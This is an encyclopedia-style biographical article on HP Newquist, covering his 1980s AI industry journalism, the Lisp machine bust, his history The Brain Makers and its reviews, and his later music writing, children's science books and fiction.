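# H. P. Newquist: AI Industry Journalist, Analyst and Author

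## What did Newquist do in the AI industry of the 1980s?

HP Newquist is an American writer and museum curator who began reporting on the artificial intelligence business in the mid-1980s. He edited the newsletter AI Trends, which covered the business, and published a history of it, *The Brain Makers*, in 1994. He has written more than thirty books, founded the National Guitar Museum and curated a touring exhibition on AI. His byline in the 1980s was Harvey Newquist III or Harvey P. Newquist III. The Data General executive Harvey P. Newquist is a different person.

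### Expert systems and Lisp machines

In the 1980s, the AI industry mainly sold expert systems and the computers on which people wrote them. An expert system is a program that applies rules gathered from human specialists to a problem such as a diagnosis or a complicated equipment order. Each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". A separate component, the inference engine, chains the rules together, and O'Connell (1989) explained two ways of doing so in *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for Macintosh programmers. Forward chaining begins with the known facts and derives whatever follows from them, which can produce far more conclusions than the user wants. Most diagnostic systems used backward chaining, which begins with a hypothesis, such as a blocked valve in a pump, then searches for rules that would support it and asks the user for any fact the program lacks.

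A "knowledge engineer" had to get the rules from the specialist and published sources, then check that the set was complete. Vendors sold "shells" that supplied the engine and the editing tools, and customers had to add the rules.

The industry's showpiece was XCON, an expert system built to help salesmen choose the right parts for an order from among tens of thousands. Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer maker, started it in 1978 with John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, and it went into service in 1981. For several years it was the only commercial expert system by which companies could judge the technology's worth, according to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*. Investment still came, and Shaw (1983), in *AI Emerges From the Shadows*, reported more than 20 new AI companies in two years. Vendors at the American AI association's 1984 convention kept announcing that AI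 had come of age, according to George Johnson's *Machinery of the Mind*. A year later, a research conference in Los Angeles drew 10,000 people, including military officers, investment bankers and headhunters, while a similar meeting five years earlier had drawn 900 academics, according to Time's *How to Clone an Expert*.

Most American researchers wrote their AI programs in Lisp, a language that stores both programs and data as lists that can grow and shrink while the program runs. This flexibility uses a lot of memory, and the shared computers of the 1970s had too little. *Symbolics, Inc*, a study that Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues wrote as MIT students in the late 1990s, describes how engineers at MIT's AI Laboratory then designed a single-user computer around the language. The commercial versions had hardware that labelled each piece of data by type and special instructions that helped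 to reclaim memory a program had finished with. Twenty-one founders, most of them from the laboratory, set up Symbolics in 1980 to sell these "Lisp machines". Lisp Machine Inc., Texas Instruments and Xerox competed with it.

In an advertisement collected in *1986 Whos Who in AI The Ads* (1986), Symbolics celebrated its 1,000th machine and listed its customers as universities, branches of government and a growing number of Fortune 500 companies. Many of the researchers who bought from Symbolics paid with money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme, better known as Star Wars.

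The weak point of Lisp machines was their price. In 1988 a machine in Symbolics' 3600 series cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while Sun workstations that could run Lisp well enough for development started at $14,000 and could also do other work. Sun's machines had not been good enough until the mid-1980s. Personal computers were becoming an alternative too. Shepard (1987), in *80386 Promises a New Age for AI*, welcomed Intel's new processor as an affordable base for expert systems. According to O'Connell, the high-end shells had cost $60,000 a copy and ran only on $90,000 computers, but by 1989 a buyer could get a fast PC and a PC edition of one of them for about $30,000.

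This led to losses at Symbolics, the market leader. Glenn Zorpette reported in May 1988, in a newspaper of the engineers' society IEEE, that the company had lost over $25 million on fiscal 1987 sales of $104 million, and another $7.2 million in the next two quarters. (Horton (1988) copied much of the article to Usenet, the discussion network, under the heading "Re: Symbolics stock".) The sales figure is consistent with Graylin and colleagues' figures for product and service revenue, which add up to $103.7 million for fiscal 1987.

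| Fiscal year | Products ($ million) | Services ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 |

Product sales fell by 45% in two years, and training and consulting came nowhere near filling the gap.

Graylin and colleagues put more weight on Symbolics itself than on cheap competition. Its engineers designed for people like themselves, and they shipped the 3600 series about a year late and the next generation about two years late. Many customers wanted the software without the machine, but Symbolics did not switch completely to selling software until 1993. Funding from the Star Wars missile defense program also declined. Thomas J. Martin, who directed the AI program at the consultancy Arthur D. Little, told Zorpette that people had vastly underestimated the training needed to use the technology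 at all.

Texas Instruments was also in trouble. Tech Monitor reported that it lost money on its industrial automation and AI operations in 1987, partly because a major customer, presumably Lisp Machine Inc., had gone bankrupt. The four start-ups that had led the expert-systems software business all lost money and cut staff. A period like this, in which funding for AI and confidence in it fall sharply, is called an "AI winter". The Boston Globe used the metaphor in December 1988, in a story headed "AI Alley's Longest Winter". Companies still had several hundred larger expert systems and several thousand smaller ones at work at the end of 1989, many of them on modest jobs such as help desks and equipment troubleshooting.

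### The newsletter business and AI Trends

A company thinking of spending $100,000 on a Lisp machine had good reason to wonder whether the vendor would still exist in three years, and newsletter analysts sold answers to such questions. In the same 1986 collection of advertisements, AIM Publications of Natick, Massachusetts, offered a monthly with vendor and product details and five-year market forecasts, as well as longer reports and custom research. A competitor promised to track new companies, military applications and the growth potential of AI. A summary of the *Spang Robinson Report, March 1987*, which a reader posted to Usenet, describes an interview with someone from the database company Ashton-Tate, a two-page table of firms' plans for joining AI to databases, and a few items of deal news. The general trade press also used the editors as expert sources. Shaw's figure of 20 new companies,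 for instance, came from Louis Robinson, who edited one of these publications.

In 1987 Newquist edited the AI Trends newsletter, was a contributing editor of the trade paper Computerworld, and wrote "In Practice", a monthly column in the magazine AI Expert. The author's note to his article *Will the Real AI Language Please Stand Up?*, in the July 1987 issue of the magazine Computer Language, lists these posts and is the best contemporary evidence for them. The *Artificial Intelligence* page of his website adds a column in The Expert Systems Journal, without dates. Later biographical notes also say he chaired two conferences in 1987, the Artificial Intelligence & Advanced Technology Conference and the Expert Systems Conference of the Society for Machine Intelligence. The July note mentions neither, but it is only two sentences long, so the omission is weak evidence against them.

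Graylin and colleagues list four annual reports, *AI Trends '85* to *AI Trends '88*, each subtitled "A comprehensive Annual Report of the AI Industry", with Newquist as author and DM Data as publisher. Other writers cited the 1988 volume under DM Data's name alone. The reports and the *AI Trends* newsletter shared a title and an editor, so they almost certainly belonged to one line of publications, and DM Data is the most likely publisher of both in those years. Newquist was "editor" in 1987, but one version of HP Newquist's website later calls him "publisher" and another "founder and publisher". If DM Data did publish the newsletter, the later titles would mean that he had a stake in the firm or took the newsletter over later, and it is unclear which.

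Accounts also differ on when he started. Biographical notes say he edited AI Trends from 1984, but they also date his work as an industry analyst to the late 1980s and 1990s. If Graylin and colleagues' bibliography is correct, the later dating is wrong and he had started by 1985, when DM Data published his first annual report. The evidence for 1984 is weaker. Newquist's statement that he wrote about AI for ten years before turning to his 1994 book fits that date, but ten is a round number and he has an interest in the claim.

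### What he argued

Newquist opened the July 1987 article by calling AI perhaps the most overused and abused buzzword in computing. He blamed the business press for presenting it alternately as a miracle and a swindle, vendors and users for quarrelling over how to apply it, and researchers for being preoccupied with the nature of thought. The article was mainly about programmers' disagreement over which language suited expert systems, which he thought owed a good deal to who had entered the field first.

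By his account fewer than 50 researchers, most of whom knew one another, did the early American work, and they all settled on Lisp. With no competition it became the standard, even as laboratories altered it to taste and produced some two dozen versions, some of them incompatible. French researchers meanwhile developed Prolog, a language built around logical inference. When Prolog reached the United States in the early 1980s, the Lisp camp held it off by persuading customers that it was more of a methodology than a full language. Japan chose it for the Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build knowledge-based computers, and Newquist thought the main attraction was that Prolog was not American. (His early history is loose. He had Lisp already in hand at the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave AI its name; John McCarthy designed the language two years later.)

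In Newquist's account, control then passed from the researchers to the users. Trained Lisp programmers were scarce and Lisp machines were expensive. Early in 1986, customers began to see that they could write their applications in C, the general-purpose language associated with the Unix operating system, or run Lisp on ordinary computers. Teknowledge, one of the leading expert-systems companies, had moved its S.1 tool from Lisp to C in late 1985, and two competitors planned C versions by the end of 1987. Expert systems could be written without an AI language. Donald Michie had written Expert-Ease, the most successful early tool for PCs, in FORTRAN, and IBM had an internal program in Pascal that taught music theory. Newquist did not pick a winner between C and Lisp. He told readers to ask how comfortable the programmer was with the language, which machine the application would run on, what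 the total cost would be, and then whether the application worked.

This was sensible advice and a cautious forecast. He mentioned the demise of Lisp Machine Inc. and the troubles at Symbolics as complications for anyone choosing a language, but did not say that the whole product category was finished. A year later he was blunter. In passages of *AI Trends '88* that Graylin and colleagues quote, he wrote that AI vendors who hoped to survive into the 1990s "will address the needs of DP/MIS departments. Period." He meant corporate data-processing departments, whose staff had little use for a machine that was incompatible with their IBM equipment and slow with their large databases. He also wrote that the cost of Lisp machines made it inevitable that users would look elsewhere, and he named Sun and Apollo as the companies already serving them.

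By 1988 that was more an explanation of existing trouble than a prediction, since Symbolics' product sales had been falling since fiscal 1986. It has held up well. Writing a decade later, Graylin and colleagues ranked Sun's workstations as perhaps the most harmful blow to Symbolics. Their agreement is not entirely independent, though, because they interviewed Newquist and took the price range for the 3600 series from his report.

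Analysts sold market figures, and one of Newquist's was an estimate that about 7,000 Lisp machines were installed worldwide. He suggested that this might exceed the number of experienced Lisp programmers, which he called "frightening." A year later, O'Connell gave a total of about 25,000 machines in the United States alone. Unless they were counting different things, one of them was badly off, and Symbolics' revenue favours Newquist. Symbolics, the largest supplier, sold $239 million worth of products over fiscal 1986 to 1988. That equals about 6,600 machines at $36,000 each, the bottom of its 1988 price range. Most machines cost more and some of the revenue came from other products, so the true number must have been a good deal lower, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 25,000.

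O'Connell quoted Newquist for his wit rather than his data. She called him one of her favourite AI "gadflys" and repeated his joking account of how the industry began: everyone with a doctorate in Lisp programming from MIT, Carnegie Mellon or Stanford formed a company, and investors had enough money to fund "everyone with a business plan longer than an index card". The account was exaggerated, but Symbolics roughly fit it. Its founders came mostly from one laboratory, and one of them, the engineer David Moon, later told Graylin and colleagues that a lot of the company's software "got written for its own sake".

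His columns also covered the industry's customers. In April 1987 AI Expert published his piece on American Express, and his Computerworld column "When Imperfect Man Strives To Make Perfect Machines" dealt with AI in defence. Military expert systems were controversial. Time reported that Terry Winograd, an AI pioneer turned critic, had formed a group to oppose them and worried in particular that they cut experts off from the unforeseen consequences of their own decisions. Defence also mattered commercially, because the Star Wars missile defence programme had paid for many Lisp machines. Russell Noftsker, who ran Symbolics during the boom, later said that shooting down missiles with lasers from space had been inconceivable with 1980s technology.

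### "Dean of AI" and the million words

According to some biographies, Newquist's years at AI Trends earned him the title "Dean of AI". The phrase goes back to the March 2008 version of the "About Us" page of a company called The Trend Machine, some twenty years after that work. The page is promotional copy and poor evidence of what the industry called him at the time. O'Connell, who plainly liked him, called him a "gadfly" in 1989.

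Newquist himself is the source of the claims about his output, and their wording varies. According to what looks like the older version on his website, he wrote more about AI than anyone else on the planet "for an entire decade", producing at least a million words. The newer version keeps the million words but omits the decade, saying only that he "has written more about artificial intelligence than anyone else on the planet".

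A million words in ten years is believable, since a newsletter, a monthly magazine column, other trade journalism and an annual report could together supply the necessary 8,000 or so a month. The claim that Newquist wrote more than anyone else is harder to support. Paul Harmon wrote a competing newsletter, Expert Systems Strategies, for almost ten years, as he recalled in *Artificial Intelligence Lives* (Harmon, 2000), and he also co-wrote a popular book on the subject. Ranking Newquist above him would require a count of both men's words, which the website doesn't give. The claim is much weaker still without the limit to one decade, because Newquist would then need to have written more than every researcher and journalist who has written about AI in the forty years since. Elsewhere, HP Newquist's website says only that he has written about AI for more than four decades, which fits a start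 in 1984 or 1985.

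## What does The Brain Makers say, and how has it been judged and used?

Sams Publishing, a Macmillan imprint, published Newquist's *The Brain Makers* in March 1994 as a 488-page hardback priced at $24.95. David Freedman's *Brainmakers*, which came out at about the same time, is a different book. Newquist begins with the mechanical men of ancient myth, then moves through Frankenstein's monster, the chess player that Edgar Allan Poe wrote about, Charles Babbage and Alan Turing to the Dartmouth meeting of 1956 and the university laboratories. He reaches the first AI companies by about page 190, which leaves roughly 300 pages for the 1980s and their aftermath.

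The jacket text, which Newquist reproduces on his website, promotes the book as a story about people rather than technology. It refers to "outsized egos" and describes AI as a field that took in people who had lost every other respectable job in computing.

The Relayer Group, Newquist's own media company, later reissued the book as an e-book and added "The History of Artificial Intelligence" to the subtitle. Apple Books gives the reissue a release date of 12 December 2018. Barnes & Noble, which offers it free, gives 26 February 2021, probably the day it went on sale there. The new publisher's description adds that AI "came roaring back" in 2015.

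### The boom and the collapse

A reader wrote the handiest outline of the book. In April 1994 John Nagle (1994) announced it on Usenet under the heading *"The Brain Makers", by HP Newquist*, and six days later Jorn Barger replied with a synopsis in the form of a timeline. Barger chose the entries and wrote them in his own words, jokes included. One biographical note says that people often cite the timeline Newquist himself made for the book, and it would be easy to take Barger's list for that one. (The note's only evidence is a newspaper article from June 1994, three months after publication, which is too early to show that people often cite anything.)

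In Barger's outline, the trouble starts with research funding. The Pentagon's research agency, later called DARPA, gave MIT's AI laboratory $2 million in 1963. It then cancelled its funding for robotics at Stanford in 1972 and for speech understanding in 1976. In Britain, a hostile report by Sir James Lighthill ended most AI funding in 1973. Researchers who had relied on grants began to look to industry. Symbolics and Lisp Machine Inc. started in 1980, and Teknowledge in 1981.

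Fear of Japan brought back government money for AI. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, and two years later Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, co-wrote a book warning Americans about it and appeared on Merv Griffin's television talk show. Feigenbaum had also co-founded two AI companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which could benefit from the alarm. DARPA committed $600 million over five years to the Strategic Computing Initiative. Investors took notice at the American AI association's 1984 convention in Austin, and over the next two years or so corporations put about $50 million into AI start-ups. Meanwhile, the start-ups were finding that their sales staff had little idea how to sell the products.

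Customers began to leave well before the crash. In 1985, the year Teknowledge moved to C, General Motors and Campbell's Soup found that they could run expert systems without Lisp machines. In 1986 Borland sold a version of Prolog for $99, Paperback Software sold an expert-system shell for the same price, and IBM entered the market with its own tools. By 1987 the market for Lisp machines was saturated. Lisp Machine Inc. failed, and other bankruptcies and layoffs followed. Barger compared the association's 1990 convention to a wake. Japan ended its project in 1992, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993. By the end of 1993, by Newquist's count, more than 300 AI companies had closed, gone bankrupt or been bought.

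Some of the figures can be checked against *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT master's thesis about the same companies. The $50 million is believable. Digital Equipment, Ford, Boeing and Texas Instruments put $15.1 million into Carnegie Group, an expert-systems firm that came out of Carnegie Mellon University. General Motors put $3 million or $4 million into Teknowledge, and Lockheed put at least $2 million into Inference. These investments alone total about $20 million, though some may have come after 1986, and several other corporate investors did not disclose what they paid.

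Barger's outline also has AI revenue peaking at $1 billion in 1988, a much shakier claim. Phillips warned that accurate numbers were "extremely difficult to come by" and that very reputable magazines disagreed about the same year. Her figures for the core of the business are far smaller, at $74 million for expert systems in 1985 and $200 million for Lisp machines in 1986. Forecasters in 1986 expected a market of $2 billion to $12 billion by 1990, but actual revenue averaged around $400 million. A total of $1 billion in 1988, when Symbolics was already shrinking, requires a broad definition of AI, perhaps one that includes robotics, vision systems, consulting and ordinary computers bought for AI work.

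Newquist is also the usual source for a separate billion-dollar figure, the claim that corporations were spending over that amount on AI by 1985. Most of that money went to the corporations' own AI departments, so it was not revenue for the companies he wrote about.

The count of 300 companies also needs some care, because it includes companies that were acquired as well as those that failed. Phillips followed thirteen firms and found that only two, Lisp Machine Inc. and Palladian, had disappeared altogether by 1999, though she had picked prominent firms, which were probably more likely to survive than average.

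### Palladian and Gold Hill

Palladian Software was the most extravagant failure described in the book, and Phillips drew much of her history of the company from Newquist. Its founder, Phil Cooper, had sold an earlier software company in 1982 and enrolled at MIT's Sloan School of Management to learn about AI. His 1984 master's thesis was also Palladian's business plan. Several Sloan professors agreed to advise him, and his investors included Kleiner Perkins, Venrock, Morgan Stanley and Harvard University.

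The company turned the professors' expertise into a program called the Financial Advisor, which helped finance chiefs evaluate large capital investments. It went on sale in August 1985 for $95,000 a copy, and customers also needed a Lisp machine to run it. According to Barger, Palladian released it despite "tons of bugs" and spent money like no one else.

Palladian's revenue probably never passed $3 million a year, the price of about thirty copies of its product. The company decided that the product's name was putting off buyers outside finance departments, so it renamed the product the Management Advisor in December 1986. Three months later it released a version for Apollo's cheaper general-purpose workstations. Cooper bought a billboard near MIT that listed the Garden of Eden, Plymouth Rock, Kitty Hawk and "AI Alley" as great beginnings, beside a picture of himself and his employees.

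A second product, the Operations Advisor, helped with manufacturing strategy and cost $136,000 a copy. Before the end of 1987, Palladian had sold the product itself to Carnegie Group for $30,000. Newquist wrote that Carnegie Group couldn't make it work. Carnegie's engineers moved it to the PC, and the price fell to $4,000. Cooper had resigned in August 1987, after investors had put in more than $20 million. Palladian had also lost its three best programmers, and it closed in May 1989.

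Cooper told Phillips that Palladian had been too tied to Lisp and too expensive, and that nobody could have known then that Lisp would become irrelevant to corporations. That explains the slow sales, but the sale to Carnegie Group fits the harsher account better. Carnegie paid very little and wrote its own products in Lisp, yet it still could not use the program without changing it.

Gold Hill Computers is a useful comparison because it avoided both problems Cooper named. Gerald Barber, who had a doctorate from MIT, founded it with two former classmates. In April 1984 they released Golden Common Lisp, which ran on an ordinary PC and cost $495. They had sold more than 6,000 copies by 1986. The company employed 85 people at its peak, but it still shrank. A merger with an English AI company fell through, and in March 1990 the investors forced it to lay off eleven of its last twenty-one employees.

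So a low price and common hardware were not enough. Carl Wolf, Gold Hill's chief executive, had given a more likely reason in a 1988 interview. He said AI products were selling to people who were "very, very smart", but the much larger market was everyone else.

Barger's timeline wrongly lists Gold Hill as closing in 1990. A few employees bought the company and made its former chief operating officer, Celia Wolf, chief executive. It then became profitable and was still selling Lisp tools in 1999. Phillips cited Newquist for the founders' departure but a local trade paper, Mass High Tech, for the rescue. Newquist quite possibly left the rescue out.

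### Reviews

Nagle called the book an exposé and a "fun read" in which Newquist mentioned all the major players and "generally, trashed" them. Barger also found it engaging, but thought "The Great LISP-Machine Bubble" would have been a better title given its emphasis.

The most substantial review was *The Great 1980s AI Bubble*, a two-page piece for AI Magazine by a researcher, Moravec (1994). He found the descriptions of people and events good "if glib" and the technical explanations "poor to inane", but he objected most to Newquist's attitude. Moravec thought Newquist never missed a chance to sneer at academics and fawned over executives from the best business schools, with more sneering than fawning because the first AI companies were mostly full of researchers.

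Moravec argued that this bias distorted the history as well as the tone. Newquist told the story of Stanford through the companies Feigenbaum founded, and so passed over John McCarthy's laboratory there, which had started a boom in assembly robots and industrial vision about five years before the AI boom. Newquist also dismissed Allen Newell's research on reasoning programs at Carnegie Mellon, which nobody had tried to sell, and left out the successful mathematics software Mathematica. Moravec thought the book "pretty interesting" within this "one-sided scope".

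Moravec was hardly a neutral reader, since he worked at Carnegie Mellon and had taken his doctorate at Stanford, the two neglected places. But Nagle, who enjoyed the book, described its tone in much the same way, and the jacket's joke about young geniuses who would rather share a room with a computer than with the opposite sex supports their description. Moravec's point about robots seems the most serious. By his account, the pioneering robot companies failed just as robots became essential to manufacturing, which would have been a useful earlier case for a book about failed AI companies.

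Barger may have slightly overstated his point about Newell, because when another Usenet reader asked whether the book ignored Newell and his collaborator Herbert Simon, he said it did not. Newquist seems to have corrected his 1987 mistake about the age of Lisp, since Barger's synopsis has the right date.

Newquist's website quotes four favourable notices. Omni compared the book to a celebrity memoir, Business Computer Review called it an adventure thriller, and The Washington Times found it engrossing, with lessons for the entire industry. The fourth, from The Boston Globe, reads "Newquist gives the glory days of artificial intelligence an official record." This looks like a tidied-up headline rather than a critic's verdict, because the Globe's article of 15 June 1994 ran under the headline "Artificial Intelligence Industry Observer Gives Its Days of Glory an Official Record". The other three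 are single sentences that Newquist chose. They mostly praise the storytelling, on which even Moravec partly agreed, and none says the book is accurate.

Newquist's website also says that the book "is considered the definitive history" of the attempt to make thinking machines, but doesn't say by whom. Moravec's list of omissions is a good reason to doubt that it is definitive. The book has a better claim to be the standard history of the American AI business in the 1980s, and later writers have mostly used it that way.

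### Later use

Phillips leaned on it heavily. About a fifth of the 171 notes to her chapter on AI software companies cite the book, and she thanked Newquist for his help. She also complained that it "does not analyze too deeply the reasons it happened as it did", and offered four reasons of her own:

- Many founders came from universities and had never run a business. They were used to winning government contracts with working prototypes, and had little experience of making finished products.
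- The expert-systems companies thought they were selling software, but customers could not get it working without a great deal of consulting. A consulting firm can only grow by hiring, so this disappointed investors who had expected the profits of a software company.
- The companies misread the corporate market. They sold tools instead of finished solutions, in a language that corporate computing departments did not know, and the programs connected poorly to the customers' databases. Many also missed the move to PCs.
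- They encouraged expectations that they could not meet, because the publicity brought in customers and funding.

Her criticism is only partly fair. Barger's outline of the book already includes most of this material: the hapless sales staff, the marketing excesses, and the customers leaving for C and cheaper computers. The conflict between products and consulting is missing from the outline and is probably her best addition. She also sorted the causes into a list, which Newquist apparently didn't do in his story about personalities.

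But her own cases fit the list badly. Palladian sold a finished application, as she recommended, and failed. So did Applied Expert Systems, whose program for financial planners ran on Xerox's Lisp machines. A change in tax law led its main client, Travelers Insurance, to pull out, and the company's revenue fell from $8 million or $9 million to $2 million "in a day". Neuron Data, the most successful seller of AI tools, broke her rule against selling them. It wrote an expert-system shell in C for the Macintosh, moved it to PCs and workstations, and eventually had more than ten thousand licensees. Reliance on Lisp separates the winners from the losers here better than the choice between tools and solutions does, and Newquist had been making that point to vendors since the 1980s.

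Online reference articles on the history of AI still take a good deal from the book, including its figures of a billion dollars in corporate spending and 300 lost companies, and Newquist's line that the Fifth Generation project ended "with a whimper". Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, kept a copy of the book's Google Books record from May 2016, presumably because someone there was using the book as a reference. Some articles date the book to 1994 but cite pages 501, 511 and 532. The 1994 edition had only 488 pages, so those numbers must come from a later one, and readers checking a citation need to know which edition it refers to.

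The same articles quote the book's forecast that the immediate future of commercial AI seemed to rest partly on the continued success of neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Moravec was less enthusiastic about them that year. He thought they were better than expert systems at jobs such as detecting credit fraud but unsuitable for long chains of reasoning. Newquist picked the right technology, but his timing was optimistic, since neural networks did not dominate the field until after 2012.

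## What else has Newquist written, edited and founded?

Newquist was already working in music when *The Brain Makers* came out in 1994. He was editor-in-chief of the American magazine Guitar for several years in the 1990s, and he wrote one music film and directed another. In 2008 he founded a museum, which still has no building. Most of his later books are for children, but he has also written about business and guitars, and he has published horror novels since 2019.

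### Guitar magazine and two music films

The magazine job gave Newquist access to many of the best-known rock guitarists of the time. *Guitarists*, a page on his website, offers more than thirty of his interviews and articles for download, so this part of his career is easier to check than his AI newsletters. The subjects include Jimmy Page, Eddie Van Halen and David Gilmour, as well as the folk player Bert Jansch, the avant-garde composer Glenn Branca and Vic Flick, who played guitar on the original James Bond theme. Newquist also wrote for Guitar Player, Billboard and Music Technology.

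Newquist wrote *Robbie Robertson: Going Home*, a 70-minute documentary for the Disney Channel. Robertson was the guitarist and songwriter of The Band, which backed Bob Dylan before becoming famous under its own name. The film follows him from childhood through The Band's farewell concert to his music for Martin Scorsese's films. HP Newquist's *Films* page says he wrote the screenplay and conducted the interviews, including Scorsese's. *Going Home*, a page on a website about The Band, confirms the writing credit and names Findlay Bunting as director. It also suggests that the film-makers shot the Scorsese clips themselves, which fits Newquist's account. It says the Eric Clapton clips came from a Rock and Roll Hall of Fame ceremony and its rehearsals.

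The Band website dates the film's first broadcast to 1994, but 1995 is more likely because Variety reviewed it that year and trade papers usually review television when it airs. The Emmys' *Awards Nominees and Winners* page for 1995 lists it as a nominee for outstanding cultural program, and the Emmys' *Outstanding Cultural Program* entry for Robertson also lists a nomination for music and lyrics. Newquist's website calls the film "award-winning", but any award it won was probably not an Emmy, since Robertson's entry shows only the two nominations.

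In *John Denver: A Portrait*, released on video in 1994, Denver introduces ten of his music videos, from "Leaving on a Jet Plane" to "Raven's Child", in about an hour. Biographies call the film a documentary, which is a little generous. Pitman, who reviewed it for the magazine Video Librarian, regretted the absence of some of the biggest hits but liked the film montages that accompany many of the songs, especially one about the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The Movie Browser lists Newquist as director, which agrees with his own account, but this is weak confirmation because the entry draws on a database that volunteers edit.

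### Books on music, technology and business

Newquist's guitar books grew out of his magazine work. He wrote *Legends of Rock Guitar* (Hal Leonard) with Pete Prown. His website calls it "the definitive history of rock guitarists" and also calls *The Brain Makers* the definitive history of AI. With Rich Maloof he wrote four books in the series *The Way They Play* (Backbeat Books), which teach guitarists to sound like well-known players of blues rock, acoustic rock, hard rock and metal. Prown and Maloof later became curators of his museum.

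*Music & Technology* (Billboard Books) combined his two subjects. *Virtual Reality* (Scholastic) was a children's book that came with 3-D pictures and glasses for viewing them, according to an author's note at the bookseller Fishpond. The note dates from about 2006, so this book and the next two came out before then.

*Yahoo! The Ultimate Desk Reference to the Web* (HarperCollins) was a printed guide to the best websites and a main selection of the Book of the Month Club. Yahoo itself had begun as a directory that people compiled by hand. *Space: The Next Business Frontier* (Pocket Books) was a collaboration with the television anchor Lou Dobbs, who had helped to start the website Space.com in 1999.

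The Financial Technology Watch reports had a much smaller audience. Lafferty, a publisher of banking research, issued them under titles such as *Emerging Technologies for Financial Institutions*. They are probably the closest thing in his later work to the annual AI reports of the 1980s, since both covered what new technology might do for one group of business readers.

### Science and history for young readers

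Newquist's best-documented success is in children's non-fiction. *The Great Brain Book* (Scholastic, 2005) covers the brain's structure, memory, disease and imaging, as well as the history of brain science. According to the Fishpond note, he spent several days in an operating room watching brain surgery for it. The publisher's description, reproduced by the school-book supplier Perma-Bound, includes the phrase "high interest with just a touch of yuck". One example, mentioned in SPSD's school library guide to the book, is that the Egyptians scooped out the brains of their mummies. The book is still fairly demanding, with nearly 39,000 words and an eighth-grade reading level.

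He used the same approach in *The Book of Blood* (Houghton Mifflin, 2012). According to Jonathan Hunt's review on School Library Journal's page for it, the book covers what blood meant to ancient civilisations, how medicine came to understand it, how the circulatory system works, and which animals and legendary monsters feed on it. One chapter compares human blood with that of other animals, such as horseshoe crabs, whose blue blood kills almost any bacteria it touches.

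Newquist tends to start with a strange fact and use it to explain some biology. The Horn Book's *Diseased bodies, blood, and bones*, a round-up of four titles, quotes him as saying that a cockroach can live for weeks without its head because of how the blood clots in its neck. A child who remembers this also learns that clotting seals a wound. The quoted explanation leaves out that cockroaches breathe through openings along their bodies, so they do not need a head for air.

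*Science News* approved of the method in its review of *The Book of Blood* (2012), saying that the stories "take advantage of kids' fascination for the gross" while explaining science. Hunt thought the range of subjects might limit the book's appeal, but he recommended it as a reference work. The Horn Book's praise is worded so similarly to his that the two should probably count as one opinion.

The harshest review was Jennifer Mo's (2013) of *The Book of Blood*, in the online magazine Rambles.NET. Mo found plenty of interesting material, but kept thinking that the book "could have been so much better". Her example was the horned lizard, which squirts blood from its eyes. Mo had found photographs of this online, but the book shows a lizard sitting calmly, which is a real failure for a book that relies on startling its readers.

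Three later books, all from Viking, apply science to everyday subjects. *The Book of Chocolate* (2017) follows chocolate from a bitter drink to a factory product, and *From Here to There* (2017) follows the development of transport. *Scene of the Crime* (2021) explains forensic science through real cases. Newquist has also written for children about monsters, magic and the human body.

### Awards

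The National Science Teachers Association (NSTA) has recognised five of these books by including them in its annual lists. For the older of its two lists, a panel of educators reviews the year's submissions for substantial, accurate science that is not simplified to the point of misleading readers. NSTA's *Outstanding Science Trade Books for Students K–12* (2006) includes *The Great Brain Book*, which the panel's reviewer called "a definitive resource on the brain for kids and adults". NSTA's *Outstanding Science Trade Books for Students K-12* (2013) includes *The Book of Blood*, which the reviewer admitted "may seem like an odd read".

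NSTA's newer list, *Best STEM Books*, gives more weight to problem-solving and invention than to particular scientific content. Two of its 22 winners for 2018 are by Newquist, and the 2022 list includes his *Scene of the Crime*. The 2022 list also includes Vivian Kirkfield's *From Here to There*, which is easy to confuse with Newquist's book of the same title because both are about transport.

| Year | Award or list | Book | Result |
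|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | NSTA Outstanding Science Trade Books | *The Great Brain Book* | Selected |
| 2008 | New York Public Library, Books for the Teen Age | *For Boys Only* (with Marc Aronson) | Selected |
| 2013 | NSTA Outstanding Science Trade Books | *The Book of Blood* | Selected |
| 2013 | Science Books & Films prize of the American Association for the Advancement of Science | *The Book of Blood* | Finalist |
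| 2014 | Magnolia Award, grades 3–5 | *The Book of Blood* | Winner |
| 2016 | Bank Street College, Best Children's Books | *The Human Body* | Selected |
| 2018 | NSTA Best STEM Books | *The Book of Chocolate* | Winner |
| 2018 | NSTA Best STEM Books | *From Here to There* | Winner |
| 2018 | VOYA Nonfiction Honor List | *From Here to There* | Selected |
| 2022 | NSTA Best STEM Books | *Scene of the Crime* | Winner |

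NSTA has selected HP Newquist's books five times, twice for its "Outstanding Science Book" list and three times for Best STEM Books. His website counts all five as "Outstanding Science Book" awards. *The Book of Blood* was also a finalist for the Science Books & Films prize.

The Fay B. Kaigler Children's Book Festival's *Magnolia Award Past Recipients* page confirms the 2014 win. Children in Mississippi choose the Magnolia winners, so this award is better evidence than the others that children liked the book. The book won in the category for grades 3 to 5, so these children were younger than the readers in grades 6 to 8 for whom NSTA had recommended it.

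According to the website, four of his books were also selected by the Junior Library Guild, a service that picks new books for libraries. TeachingBooks' *Book Awards & Distinctions* lists only the three Viking books, on chocolate, transport and forensics. Its coverage of the guild starts in 2012, so the fourth may be an earlier title.

### Fiction and a composition

The small horror press Bloodshot Books published Newquist's first novel, *Behemoth*, in 2019. The Horror Review described it as old-school gothic horror mixed with modern superstitions and prejudices, and Cemetery Dance magazine called it a "thriller-style creature feature". Both reviews were warm, but both outlets specialise in horror, so their praise is limited evidence of how other readers might respond. Relayer Books, his own company's imprint, published his thriller *Ten Years Gone* in November 2021, and a contributor to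 the website Kendall Reviews put it among the year's best reads. He has also written short horror fiction for anthologies.

In 2023 he published his first long musical work, *Symphony for Artificial Intelligence (Overture)*, on SoundCloud.

### The National Guitar Museum

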